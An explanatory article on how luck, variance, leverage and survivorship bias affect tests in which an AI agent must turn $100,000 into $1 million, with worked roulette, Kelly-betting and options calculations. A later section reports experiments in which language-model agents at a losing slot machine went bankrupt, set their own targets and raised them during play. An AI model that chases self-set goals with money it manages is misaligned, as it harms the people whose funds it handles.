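# Luck, variance and survivorship bias in tests that ask an AI agent to multiply money tenfold

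## The tenfold test and what chance alone can achieve

The "modern Turing test" is a proposed test of artificial intelligence in which an AI agent receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, writing to suppliers, placing orders and moving money, with little or no help from a person. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed the test in 2023. The name refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, in which a machine succeeds if a human questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Suleyman argued that chatbots had made Turing's game uninformative and that a better test would measure what a machine can get done.

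An agent passes a tenfold test if it turns a starting sum into ten times that sum, usually before a deadline. Much of the test's appeal is that a bank balance is easy to check, but luck can also produce a pass in every test of this kind. An agent with no skill that stakes $100,000 on a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1 million will reach the target one time in ten. How strongly a pass indicates skill depends on how often an unskilled agent would also pass, which depends a good deal on the rules.

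### From a retail business to any legal profit

Suleyman's first version had narrow rules. The AI would start with $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", according to Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*. He said it would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns, all with minimal oversight. In Bloomberg's account, which Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023) quotes at length, the bot finds a business opportunity, generates blueprints for a product, locates a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, and sells the item on Amazon or Walmart.com with a written listing.

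"Make $1 million" is ambiguous. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes the goal as $1 million of profit, which would leave the agent with $1.1 million, eleven times its stake. The phrase could also mean $1 million of sales, a far weaker requirement, since a shop can sell $1 million of goods at a loss. Suleyman's later phrasing, in which the agent turns $100,000 into $1 million, best fits a final balance of $1 million.

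That later phrasing also dropped most of the conditions. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quotes Suleyman asking whether an agent can "deliver a 10X return on investment", with no mention of a shop. TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman* reproduced a later post on X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported the same words on 6 January 2026. This version omits the retail platform and the time limit of a few months, leaving only the condition that the agent stay within the law.

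The difference decides which routes to $1 million count. Under the 2023 rules, an agent that bet its $100,000 at roulette or made a huge trade with borrowed money would fail even if it won, because it would have sold nothing on a retail platform. Under the 2026 wording, either agent would pass if it won, wherever the casino or broker operates legally.

A patient investor would also pass the test in the January post, because it sets no deadline and money that grows at 20% a year reaches ten times its starting value in about 12.6 years. The 2023 deadline rules out this approach, since a tenfold gain requires growth of about 47% a month over six months, or about 115% a month over three. Only the retail condition rules out gambling, because roulette takes under a minute and can meet any deadline.

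Suleyman may not have intended to loosen the test. Stellar Moments summarises a later interview with the *Financial Times* in which he again described an agent that invents a product, builds a business and markets it, and said he expected models to manage this within the year. The post on X looks like shorthand for the same idea. Others have nonetheless taken its wording literally. Metatrends cites a chatbot named Truth Terminal as proof that an agent can pass, though the chatbot's wealth came from a cryptocurrency it promoted and not from retail. Forecasters have been working with the stricter version. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) keeps the retail platform and the limit of a few months, and runs to the start of 2030. A trading win that satisfied the post on X would not, on the face of it, settle that question.

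### Early objections and the reply to them

Bloomberg published its story on 20 June 2023, and the complaint about luck appeared the same evening. In the comments on Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* (2023), one reader wrote that almost nobody can turn $100,000 into $1 million, and that those who do have prior wealth, criminal networks or luck. Another remarked that the real test of AI was apparently whether it is "good at gambling". A third calculated that if eleven bots each made a street bet at roulette (a bet on a row of three numbers), one would pass on average. A winning street bet leaves the player with twelve times the stake, which is enough to pass, but the average is slightly lower, at 0.89, because the bet wins on 3 of the 37 pockets of a European wheel.

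Other critics pointed out that an AI could pass the test by waiting instead of gambling. One Slashdot reader suggested holding an index fund, which invests in the whole market, for about 25 years. Growing tenfold in that time requires a return of 9.6% a year. Hackaday, a site for electronics enthusiasts, suggested that a spreadsheet script choosing among mutual funds could also pass, given time. It also asked how many times an AI would have to succeed, since people who have made $1 million often start new companies that fail.

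The reply to all this is that the 2023 test was never about trading. A Language Log post describes initial puzzlement at the proposal, since people don't usually treat a machine-trading system as a measure of its own intelligence rather than its designer's. Bloomberg's description changed that reading by showing that Suleyman had in mind something closer to an extended "shark tank" competition, after the television programme in which founders pitch products to investors. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* similarly says that evaluators would learn whether the AI can set goals, plan, and execute complex tasks. On this view, the $1 million is mostly a sign that the agent has done the research, planning and selling.

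This answers the roulette objection, but it is a weaker answer to luck in general because selling products is also risky. A commenter on Language Log asked how many failed products an agent gets before and after its one hit, citing fashion and gag gifts, where nearly everything fails and a lucky trend pays enormously. An agent could carry out every step of such a venture competently and still owe its tenfold return to a fad. Its work would show that it can run a shop, even if the product flopped. But one big hit is weak evidence that it can predict which product will sell.

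Kenny Easwaran, commenting on the same post, defended the test by arguing that anything able to "reliably" turn $100,000 into $1 million will quickly amass wealth and power. The arithmetic supports this, since five passes in a row, with all the money reinvested each time, would turn $100,000 into $10 billion. But his defense depends on the word "reliably", and a test judged on a single attempt cannot establish that kind of reliability.

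Repeating the test can mislead, because an agent with real skill might well pass once and then fail after competitors copy its method. A tester who insists on an identical repeat performance would then wrongly conclude that the first success was luck. A Slashdot reader argued that either the first success was a fluke or competitors will copy whatever the agent did until it stops working. The claim about copying is too strong, since plenty of businesses stay profitable after others imitate them.

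### Edge, variance, leverage and survivorship

Estimating how often an agent could pass by luck requires a definition of an agent that relies only on luck. That definition depends on expected profit, which is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent bets $100 on the toss of a fair coin. If a win pays $100, the expected profit is zero, and the bet is a fair game. If a win pays only $95, the expected profit is minus $2.50, and the game is subfair. If a win pays $110, the expected profit is $5 per toss before costs. An edge is a positive expected profit per bet or trade after costs, so the agent has an edge in this last case if its costs are below $5 per toss. A no-edge agent is one whose bets all have an expected profit of zero or less.

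Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around their average. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. Suppose three agents each have $100,000. The first keeps the money, the second bets it all on a fair coin and ends with $200,000 or nothing, and the third spends it all on a one-in-ten chance of $1 million. All three have an expected final wealth of $100,000, but their standard deviations are zero, $100,000 and $300,000, and only the third can pass a tenfold test. A pass mark far above the starting sum therefore favours high-variance strategies, whether or not the person who set it intended that.

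The usual way to get more variance in a financial market is leverage, which means holding a position larger than one's own money, generally by borrowing. An agent with $100,000 that borrows another $400,000 and buys $500,000 of shares has a leverage of five. A 10% rise in the shares earns it $50,000, half its own money, and a 20% fall loses all of its own money. Leverage creates no edge, because shares with zero expected profit still have zero expected profit at five times the size, and the interest on the loan makes the position slightly subfair.

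Survivorship bias is the error of judging from the attempts that remain visible after the failures have disappeared. If 1,000 agents with no edge each gamble $1 million on a one-in-ten chance of multiplying it tenfold, about 100 will succeed. If the owners of those 100 publish their results and the other owners quietly shut their agents down, a reader will find about 100 successes and no failures, and could easily conclude that these agents are good at making money.

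### Why luck succeeds at most one time in ten

An agent that has no edge and cannot owe money has at most a 10% chance of a tenfold return, whatever its strategy. This holds whether it bets once or a million times, raises its stakes after losses or after wins, or switches from cards to currencies. The proof takes three steps.

The agent starts with a stake S and ends with wealth W. It passes if W is at least 10S, and p is the probability that it passes.

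1. The expected value of W is at most S. Each bet adds zero or less to expected wealth, whatever happened in the bets before it, so no sequence of bets can raise the expectation above the starting figure.
2. The expected value of W is also at least p × 10S. Passing outcomes have total probability p and are worth at least 10S each. The failing outcomes cannot pull the average below that, because wealth never falls below zero.
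3. Together these give p × 10S ≤ S, and dividing both sides by 10S leaves p ≤ 1/10.

Steps 2 and 3 are an instance of Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/k chance of reaching k times its average.

A reader in the Slashdot thread joked that if ten bots with $100,000 each gave all their money to one of them, that bot would pass the test. It would hold exactly $1 million and the other nine would have nothing. The joke illustrates the proof, because fair betting also moves money around without adding any on average. Each bot that multiplies its stake tenfold must therefore be balanced, on average, by nine that lose everything.

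The 10% bound cannot be lowered for fair games, because a single fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of winning reaches it exactly. In a subfair game, the chance of reaching the target is below 10% even with bold play, which means staking everything or, if less is needed, just enough to reach the target.

The argument so far covers wealth at a closing date, but the same limit of one in ten applies if the agent can pass by reaching the target at any moment before then. For example, an agent might reach $1 million on Tuesday and lose it all by Friday, and an owner who is watching could announce success on Tuesday. Jean Ville, a French mathematician, proved the inequality that covers this case in 1939. Imagine a twin that copies the agent's every bet until its wealth first reaches ten times the stake, then stops betting. The twin has no edge either, because not betting has an expected profit of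 zero, and it never owes money. It finishes with at least ten times the stake exactly when the original agent reaches the target at some point. Markov's inequality applies to the twin's final wealth, so the agent's chance of ever reaching the target before the closing date is at most one in ten, however distant that date is.

A tenfold return is enough to reject, at the 10% significance level, the claim that the agent has no edge. Many sciences use a stricter 5% level, which would require a twentyfold return, and a 1% level would require a hundredfold one. These figures apply to a single stake. Each further $100,000 that the owner supplies gives an agent with no edge another chance, of up to one in ten, to reach a tenfold return.

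### When the bound does not hold

Each assumption in the proof can fail, and the most dangerous failure is debt that the agent never repays. Suppose an agent with $100,000 borrows $800,000 and bets the whole $900,000 on a fair coin. On heads it has $1.8 million, repays the loan and keeps $1 million. On tails it has nothing and still owes $800,000. If the lender can never collect, the agent has a 50% chance of passing the test without any edge, five times what the bound permits. The game is still fair if the debt is counted, because half of $1 million less half of $800,000 is the original $100,000. The agent's extra chance of passing comes from the lender's risk of losing the loan. Anyone who scores a tenfold test therefore has to count unpaid debts as negative wealth and ask who would have borne the loss.

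A rising market breaks the other assumption, that expected profit is zero or less, because an agent can have a positive expected return just by holding shares, without any skill. If the market multiplies expected wealth by G over the length of the test, the same proof gives a limit of G/10. At an expected return of 10% a year, the limit rises only from 10% to 11% after one year, so the correction is small for short tests. The limit is about 19% after seven years and reaches 100% after a little over 24 years, when it no longer rules anything out. These figures quantify the index-fund objection and show why the missing deadline in the January 2026 wording matters.

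The remaining exception is a real edge, which the test is meant to detect. How much an edge raises the chance of passing depends on how much time the agent has to use it. A tight deadline prevents an agent from passing through patient investing, but it can also make skilled agents hard to tell from lucky ones. Suppose an agent wins an even-money bet 60% of the time, which is a large edge. If it has time for only four bets, it can stake everything each time and pass by winning all four. The probability of that is about 13%, close to the 10% achievable by luck. With no limit on the number of bets, it can stake a fifth of its money each time. Its money then typically grows by about 2% per bet and reaches ten times the starting amount after about 115 bets, and the agent is almost certain to pass eventually.

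### What a single pass is worth

Suppose that 1% of agents are skilled and always pass, and that the rest have no edge but gamble as effectively as the bound allows, which gives each a 10% chance of passing. Out of 1,000 agents, the 10 skilled ones pass, and so do about 99 of the other 990. An agent picked at random from these 109 has a 10/109, or about 9%, chance of being skilled. Passing is real evidence of skill, since it raises the probability from 1% to 9%, but an agent that passes is still about ten times more likely to be lucky than skilled.

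The probability that an agent that passes is skilled depends heavily on the share of agents assumed to be skilled at the start. If a tenth of all agents were skilled, one pass would raise the probability to 53%, and if half were skilled, to 91%. The probability is lower if skilled agents sometimes fail. If 1% of agents were skilled and each had a one-half chance of passing, it would be about 5% after a pass.

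Most of the disagreement between Suleyman's critics and his defenders comes down to how the unskilled agents behave. An agent with no edge has at most a 10% chance of passing, and its chance is that high only if it gambles for the target. If the 990 no-edge agents instead ran small, cautious shops, and only one in a thousand made a tenfold return, there would be about one lucky pass beside the ten skilled ones, and a 91% chance that a passing agent was skilled. An observer who can inspect an agent's transactions can often tell whether it gambled. Someone who sees only the final balance should probably assume that it did, because a developer who knows that the pass mark is ten times the stake has good reason to build an agent that gambles for it. Under the 2023 retail condition, an agent could still have passed by selling a lucky fad, but well under one in ten unskilled agents would have done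 so, since few products multiply anyone's money by ten in a few months.

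## Reaching ten times the stake at a roulette table

Roulette's probabilities are known exactly, so the game shows how close an agent with no edge can come to the one-in-ten bound. A bet on red pays even money, so a $100 stake either wins $100 or is lost. A European wheel has 37 pockets, including 18 red ones and a green zero, so red has a 48.6% chance. Most American wheels have a second zero, which lowers the chance to 18 in 38, or 47.4%. On average, the casino keeps 1/37 (2.7%) of each stake with one zero and 1/19 (5.3%) with two. The agent in this section starts with $100,000 and plays until it has $1 million or nothing, with no deadline at first.

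### Bold play on red

In 1965 Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that bold play gives the highest chance of reaching a target in a subfair even-money game. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) gives the bold stake as the smaller of f and 1 − f, where f is the gambler's fortune as a fraction of the target. An agent that plays boldly therefore bets everything until it has half the target.

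Three wins in a row take the agent from $100,000 to $200,000, $400,000 and then $800,000. It then needs only $200,000 more, so it stakes that amount. If it loses, it has $600,000 and stakes $400,000. Another loss puts it back at $200,000, so the game involves only five balances between zero and the target.

Let w be the chance of red and x the chance of passing from $800,000. The agent can pass from there by winning at once, by losing and then winning, or by losing twice and climbing back from $200,000 to $800,000 with two wins. This gives

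x = w + (1 − w)w + (1 − w)²w²x,

and solving for x gives

x = w(2 − w) / (1 − w²(1 − w)²).

Reaching $800,000 takes three wins, so the chance of passing from $100,000 is w³x. In a fair game, w is 1/2 and x is 0.8, so the chance is exactly 10%. It is about 9.0% on a wheel with one zero and about 8.2% on a wheel with two.

To prove that bold play is optimal, it is enough to show that no other stake, at any balance, improves the agent's chances if it plays boldly afterwards. For example, an agent that opens with a cautious $50,000 bet on the two-zero wheel and then plays boldly passes 8.04% of the time, compared with 8.19% if it plays boldly from the start. No other stake does better at any balance, so a series of departures from bold play cannot help either.

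### What the casino takes

Bold play has an advantage because it stakes little money in total. An agent that finishes with either $1 million or nothing has an expected final balance of $1 million times its chance of passing. That balance also equals the starting $100,000 minus the casino's average take, which is a fixed share of everything the agent stakes. The agent's chance of passing is therefore 10%, minus the casino's average take divided by $1 million.

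On the two-zero wheel, an agent using bold play makes fewer than two bets and stakes about $343,000 in total, on average. The casino keeps an average of a nineteenth of that, about $18,000, which lowers the agent's chance of passing from 10% to 8.2%. An agent that bets $10,000 at a time makes about 190 bets on average and stakes about $1.9 million. A nineteenth of that is about $100,000, so on average the casino takes practically all the agent's money, and the agent passes about 5 times in 100,000.

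Betting on a single number needs even less turnover. The bet pays 35 to 1, so the agent can open with about $25,714 and reach $1 million if it wins. If it loses, it raises the stake slightly so that a win would still bring it to $1 million. After three losses it has about $20,600, which is too little to reach the target in one win, so it stakes everything and continues with about $743,000 if it wins. On a wheel with two zeros, the agent passes about 9.4% of the time with this strategy, slightly more often than with bold play on red, although the casino takes the same share of each stake.

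| Strategy | Average total staked, two zeros | Chance of passing, one zero | Chance of passing, two zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers, bold play | $105,000 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Red, bold play | $343,000 | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Red, $10,000 a bet | $1,900,000 | 0.3% | 0.005% |

In a fair game, all three strategies would pass exactly 10% of the time. The wide gaps in the table come entirely from the casino's share, which makes the chance of a lucky pass depend heavily on how an agent bets. A developer who wants a pass and has no edge has the best chance with a few very large bets.

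A limit on stakes would make this much harder. Schweinsberg cites a proof by J. Ernest Wilkins that bold play on red, with each stake cut to the limit where necessary, is still the best strategy if the limit is a third of the target, a quarter, a fifth and so on. Schweinsberg's own result is that for some other limits a slightly smaller stake is occasionally better. With a limit of $100,000 on the two-zero wheel, the best possible chance from betting on red is 5.9%. With a limit of $10,000, bold play becomes the equal $10,000 bets in the table, so no way of betting on red can pass more than about 5 times in 100,000. A tester who wanted to use a stake limit would have to limit winnings too, because a winning $10,000 bet on a single number pays $350,000.

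Concentrating money also helps when bets run at the same time, which is closer to launching products than to playing roulette. Suppose each product is a fair bet, with a one-in-twenty chance of returning twenty times its cost and otherwise returning nothing. An agent that splits $100,000 equally between two products passes if either succeeds, a chance of 9.75%. If it spreads the money equally over ten products, it needs five successes, and its chance falls to about 6 in 100,000. *Optimizing Stakes in Simultaneous Bets* (Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis, 2020) proves that this kind of concentration is best for some ranges of odds and targets, including those in this example, but the general claim is still a conjecture.

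### Doubling after losses

Martingale doubling is a popular alternative that looks much safer. The agent bets $1,000 on red and doubles its bet after every loss. When red comes up, the agent recovers its losses since the last win, makes a $1,000 profit, and goes back to betting $1,000.

Six straight losses cost $1,000 + $2,000 + $4,000 + $8,000 + $16,000 + $32,000, or $63,000. An agent that began with $100,000 then has only $37,000 left and can't place the next stake of $64,000. On a wheel with two zeros, this happens in about 2.1% of cycles. The other 97.9% each earn $1,000, so the average result is a loss of about $360 per cycle.

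An agent's record looks excellent until it hits a long losing run. About 56% of agents complete their first 27 cycles without a failure, so their accounts show 27 profits in a row. But an agent needs 900 completed cycles to reach $1 million. Although its growing balance lets it cover longer losing runs (seven losses once it has $127,000, eight once it has $255,000), it gets there only about 0.6% of the time if it quits when it cannot cover the next stake.

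Doubling the bet after each loss cannot raise the chance of reaching ten times the stake above one in ten, because every bet on red loses money on average, whatever its size. It produces many small gains and an occasional loss large enough to outweigh them.

### An agent with a real edge

Now suppose the agent wins 55% of its even-money bets, perhaps because it has found a biased wheel. If it plays boldly, the formula above gives it a 14% chance of passing, which is hardly better than luck. If it makes equal $10,000 bets, it passes about 87% of the time, and with $1,000 bets it is almost certain to pass.

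Small bets fail without an edge because luck matters less over many bets. They work well here for the same reason, since each bet now adds to the agent's expected wealth. However, smaller bets take longer. The $10,000 bettor needs about 770 bets on average and the $1,000 bettor about 9,000.

John Kelly worked out in 1956 how to balance growth against the risk of ruin. An agent that stakes a fixed fraction f of its money on each even-money bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + f when it wins and by 1 − f when it loses. Over many bets, its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of those factors, p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), where p is its chance of winning. This average is highest at f = 2p − 1, the Kelly fraction for even-money bets. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for a bet that pays r dollars in profit per dollar staked, f = (rp − (1 − p))/r.

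For an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, the Kelly fraction, which is the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth, is 10%. Wealth then typically grows by about 0.5% per bet and reaches ten times the starting sum after about 460 bets. An agent that stakes 20% each time has a higher expected profit on every bet, but its typical growth is slightly below zero because recovering from a 20% loss takes a 25% gain. On an ordinary roulette wheel the Kelly fraction is negative, so a Kelly bettor would not play.

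Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to bet for 30 minutes on a simulated coin that they knew came up heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics or finance, or young finance professionals. They could keep their winnings up to $250, ten times the stake. In simulations, players who always bet the same fraction of their money on heads, from 10% to 20%, reached the cap 95% of the time.

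Only 21% of the participants reached the tenfold cap, even counting anyone who finished with at least $200, and 28% went bust. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip, and two thirds bet on tails at least once. Several told the experimenters that doubling after a loss seemed the best approach. The participants learned the size of the cap only when they made a bet that could reach it, so most were not aiming for a tenfold return. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent with a large edge can fail a tenfold test solely because it sizes its bets badly.

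### How a deadline changes the best strategy

A skilled agent with plenty of time should bet small, but one with a deadline may need to bet more. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2014) gives the example of a gambler who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to turn $100 into $200. Betting $1 at a time makes success almost certain but takes 500 rounds on average. Betting about a tenth of the money each round succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds. Betting everything takes one round and succeeds 60% of the time.

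They also show how to find the best strategy for a given number of bets. Let F(i, T) be the highest possible chance of reaching the target from i dollars with T bets left. For each permitted stake s, the chance is

p × F(i + s, T − 1) + (1 − p) × F(i − s, T − 1),

and F(i, T) is the largest of these values. A computer can start with T = 0, where only an agent already at the target succeeds, and work backwards to the full number of bets.

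With even-money bets, an agent can start with $1 million divided by 2ⁿ and bet all of it on each result in a particular sequence of n wins and losses. Each correct bet doubles the money, so the agent has $1 million if the whole sequence occurs. Covering several sequences takes that starting amount for each, so $100,000 covers a tenth of all possible sequences. In a fair game all sequences are equally likely, so it doesn't matter which ones the agent covers. An agent that wins 55% of the time should cover the sequences with the most wins, because those are the most likely.

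| Bets allowed | Wins needed under the best strategy | Chance of passing with a 55% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9% |
| 20 | 14, sometimes 13 | 20% |
| 100 | 57, occasionally 56 | 39% |
| 500 | 265, occasionally 264 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 521, occasionally 520 | 97% |

With four bets, the skilled agent passes less often than an unskilled one that finds a single fair bet at nine to one. With 100 bets, the skilled agent can pass 39% of the time, but only by taking far more risk than Kelly's formula recommends. An agent that stakes 10% of its money each time needs 64 wins to finish 100 bets with a tenfold gain. This happens about 4% of the time, or slightly more often if the agent stops as soon as it reaches the target. The best strategy starts with a stake between about $14,000 and $20,000 and becomes more extreme if the result is still undecided near the end. After winning 56 of the first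 99 bets, the agent typically has $500,000 and stakes all of it on the last bet.

Suleyman's original "few months" would give an agent plenty of time for thousands of small bets, if it could find that many with an edge. An agent that finds only one good opportunity a day has about as many bets as the 100-bet agent in the table, and an observer who saw it stake everything on the last day could easily mistake it for a gambler.

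### When the agent has to estimate its edge

All these calculations assume that the agent knows its chance of winning. Outside a casino, it usually has to estimate that chance. If the true chance is 55% but the agent believes it is 60%, Kelly's formula gives a stake of 20% instead of 10%, and staking that much is enough to wipe out the agent's growth, as shown above.

Grady and colleagues tested how well AI agents handle this problem by having language models bet on a simulated 2023–24 season of English Premier League football. The models received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and could write and run their own forecasting programs. They had to bet at least a penny on each match day. The aim was to maximise the long-run growth of a bankroll, which the paper scales to £100,000. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, close to the casino's share on a two-zero wheel, so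 a model had to be distinctly better than the market to make money.

Every model lost money on average over five runs of the season, each with a different seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Several models were ruined in some of their runs. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and a tester who had seen only one of those three would have wrongly concluded that the model was profitable on average. Better models have appeared since, and one season of football is a narrow test. Grady and colleagues also concede that the data or the software around the models may have held them back.

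### Language models at a losing slot machine

An agent with no edge would do best not to bet, unless it was given a target it can reach only by gambling. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models stop when they should. Six models each started with $100 at a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% of each bet. A model could bet or stop before every round. In half the games the stake was fixed at $10, and in the other half the model chose it, from $5 to $100. Both conditions used the same 32 versions of the prompt, some of which told the model to set itself a target amount. The researchers ran each combination 50 times per model, for 19,200 games in all.

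Every model went bankrupt far more often when it could choose its stake. The researchers measured the effect of goals mainly with another game, in which a model could leave with its money or choose among three gambles. In the runs with the two open-weight models, LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles offered a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 10% chance of 9 times. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so a preference for the last one is purely a preference for higher variance.

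| Model | Slot machine, fixed stake | Slot machine, chosen stake | Three gambles, no goal | Three gambles, own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% | 16% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% | 6% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3% | 48% | 51% | 68% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5% | 11% | 11% |

*Share of games that ended in bankruptcy, from Lee and colleagues.*

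Asking a model to set its own goal nearly doubled the average bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to about 36%. It also raised the share of choices that went to the riskiest gamble from 26–32% to 38–42%. Telling a model to maximise the reward, without asking it to set a goal, made almost no difference in this game. On a strict count, models with a goal raised it during play in 25–37% of games.

The result fits the mathematics of a tenfold test, in which higher variance improves the chance of reaching the target. But the models chose their own targets, and the game paid nothing extra for reaching them, so stopping at once was still the best decision. Their bankruptcies therefore resulted from mistakes, whereas an agent told to multiply its stake tenfold can go broke without making one. If it plays boldly on red at a two-zero wheel, it goes broke about 92% of the time, even though no other way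 of betting on red gives it a better chance of reaching the target.

The models at the slot machine didn't play boldly, either. When LLaMA could choose its stakes, it bet about $20 a round. On average, it staked $570 per game, nearly six times its starting money, and lost about $60. That is close to the worst approach for reaching a high target, because each additional bet adds to the expected loss. In a further experiment, LLaMA went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Most of the damage seems to come from decisions made after a loss, as with martingale doubling.

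When the models were told that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best, LLaMA's bankruptcy rate with freely chosen stakes fell from 82% to 47%, and Gemini's from 32% to 2%. All six models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current agents. The effect of a goal was also much weaker in the two open-weight models, and for Gemma it was indistinguishable from zero.

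*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a later, related experiment, gave GPT-4.1 different personas and tested it on three slot machines without telling it how they worked. One machine was fair, one was losing, and one had a chance of winning that rose after each loss. The experiment does not replicate the finding about goals.

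## Reaching ten times the stake with leverage and options

An agent can take the same gamble in financial markets as in a casino, for example by buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent that spends $100,000 on an option paying $1 million multiplies its money tenfold if the event happens. This is a fair bet if the event has a 10% chance, so the price implies a probability near 10%.

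Interest, fees and risk premiums move the true probability away from that figure. If the contract pays in a year and a savings account earns 4%, the buyer gives up $104,000 for a chance at $1 million, so the break-even probability is 10.4%. If $5,000 of the price is the dealer's fee, the gamble is worth about $95,000, and the chance of winning is nearer 9.5%. A risk premium is the extra return that investors demand for taking a risk they dislike. Contracts that pay out in a crash work as insurance, so people pay more for them than the odds justify. For the opposite reason, contracts that pay out when the whole market rises tend to cost a little less than the odds justify.

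Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, proved that buying the right digital option gives an investor the best possible chance of reaching a given sum by a given date. Bold play does the same for a gambler at a roulette table. The proof covers any trading strategy, because a trader can reproduce the option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding in the underlying share.

An ordinary call option, which gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price called the strike, works less well. For a share that costs $100 and has an annual volatility of 50% (the approximate standard deviation of its returns over a year), the standard pricing model, ignoring interest, prices a three-month call with a strike of $135 at about $1.62. The call returns at least ten times its cost only if the share finishes above $151, which has a 3.8% chance, and no other strike does noticeably better. The call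 is fairly priced, but much of its value comes from outcomes that pay either less than ten times its cost or more. A digital option that pays if the share finishes above $133.50 returns exactly ten times its cost or nothing, and it succeeds 10% of the time. Traders can approximate a digital option by buying a call and selling another with a slightly higher strike, which caps the payoff.

### Perpetual futures, margin and liquidation

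An agent can also reach a tenfold return with a leveraged position. In cryptocurrency markets the usual instrument is the perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of an asset and never expires. The buyer gains when the price rises and loses when it falls, without owning the asset. Regular payments between buyers and sellers, called funding, keep the contract's price close to the asset's. Buyers pay sellers when the contract is more expensive than the asset, and sellers pay buyers when it is cheaper.

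To open a position, the agent deposits margin, which is money to cover its losses. With $100,000 of margin and a $1 million position, its leverage is ten, so a 1% rise earns $10,000 and a 10% fall would use up the whole deposit. Before that happens, the exchange forcibly closes the position, or liquidates it, when the remaining margin drops below a set share of the position's value. If that share is 5%, liquidation comes after a fall of about 5.3% and leaves the agent about $47,000 before fees.

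If the agent leaves its $1 million position alone, it needs a 90% rise to pass. With no edge and no deadline, the chance that the price rises 90% before it falls 5.3% is about 5.5%. The chance is below 10% because the agent still has $47,000 after a 5.3% fall and can gamble that too. The deadline is a bigger obstacle, because an asset with 50% annual volatility has less than a 1% chance of rising 90% at any point in the next three months.

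### The chance of touching $1 million

An agent in a hurry can do better by enlarging its position as it wins and reducing it as it loses, so that its leverage stays constant. Let

s = leverage × annual volatility × √years,

which measures how widely the agent's possible balances spread out by the deadline. If the agent has no edge, its chance of touching ten times its stake before then is

P = Φ(−ln 10/s − s/2) + 0.1 × Φ(−ln 10/s + s/2).

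Here ln 10 is about 2.303, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) is below x. The first term is the chance that the balance is above the target at the deadline. The second is the chance that the balance reached the target earlier and then fell back. As s grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches 0.1, so P approaches the one-in-ten bound without crossing it.

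For an asset with 50% annual volatility and a three-month deadline, s is a quarter of the leverage. At a leverage of four, s is 1 and P is Φ(−2.80) + 0.1 × Φ(−1.80), or about 0.6%.

| Leverage | Chance of touching $1 million | Chance of having at least $1 million at the deadline | Median final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | $61,000 |
| 8 | 6% | 1.6% | $13,500 |
| 12 | 9% | 1.2% | $1,100 |
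| 16 | 9.7% | 0.5% | $34 |

*The last two columns assume that the agent keeps trading after it reaches the target.*

At a leverage of 16, nearly one agent in ten reaches $1 million at some point, but if they all keep trading, only one in 200 has that much at the deadline. More than half end with under $100. A tester therefore needs to decide in advance whether reaching $1 million at any point is enough to pass.

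More time has the same effect as more leverage. Fourfold leverage held for a year gives the same 6% chance as eightfold leverage held for three months, because s is 2 in both cases.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the agent rebalances continuously, that trading is free and that prices never jump. In practice, trading has fees, and they add up faster the more often the agent rebalances. At a leverage of 16, a 1% rise in the price increases the agent's balance by 16% but its position by only 1%. To restore its leverage, the agent has to spend 2.4 times its original balance on more of the asset. If it rebalances once a day, it trades about five times its balance on an average day. A fee of 0.05% of each trade would cost it about 0.25% of its balance a day, or about a fifth over three months. Hourly rebalancing would cost nearly five times as much, and continuous rebalancing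 would cost an unlimited amount.

Funding payments add to the cost because they apply to the whole position. At a leverage of 16, a charge of 0.03% a day takes nearly 0.5% of the agent's own money each day. If the agent continues until it has $1 million or nothing, every $10,000 of average costs lowers its chance of passing by one percentage point, as the casino's take does at roulette.

Rebalancing less often saves fees but exposes the agent to larger price moves. An asset with 50% annual volatility typically moves about 2.6% in a day, and at a leverage of 16, a fall of 6.25% wipes out the account.

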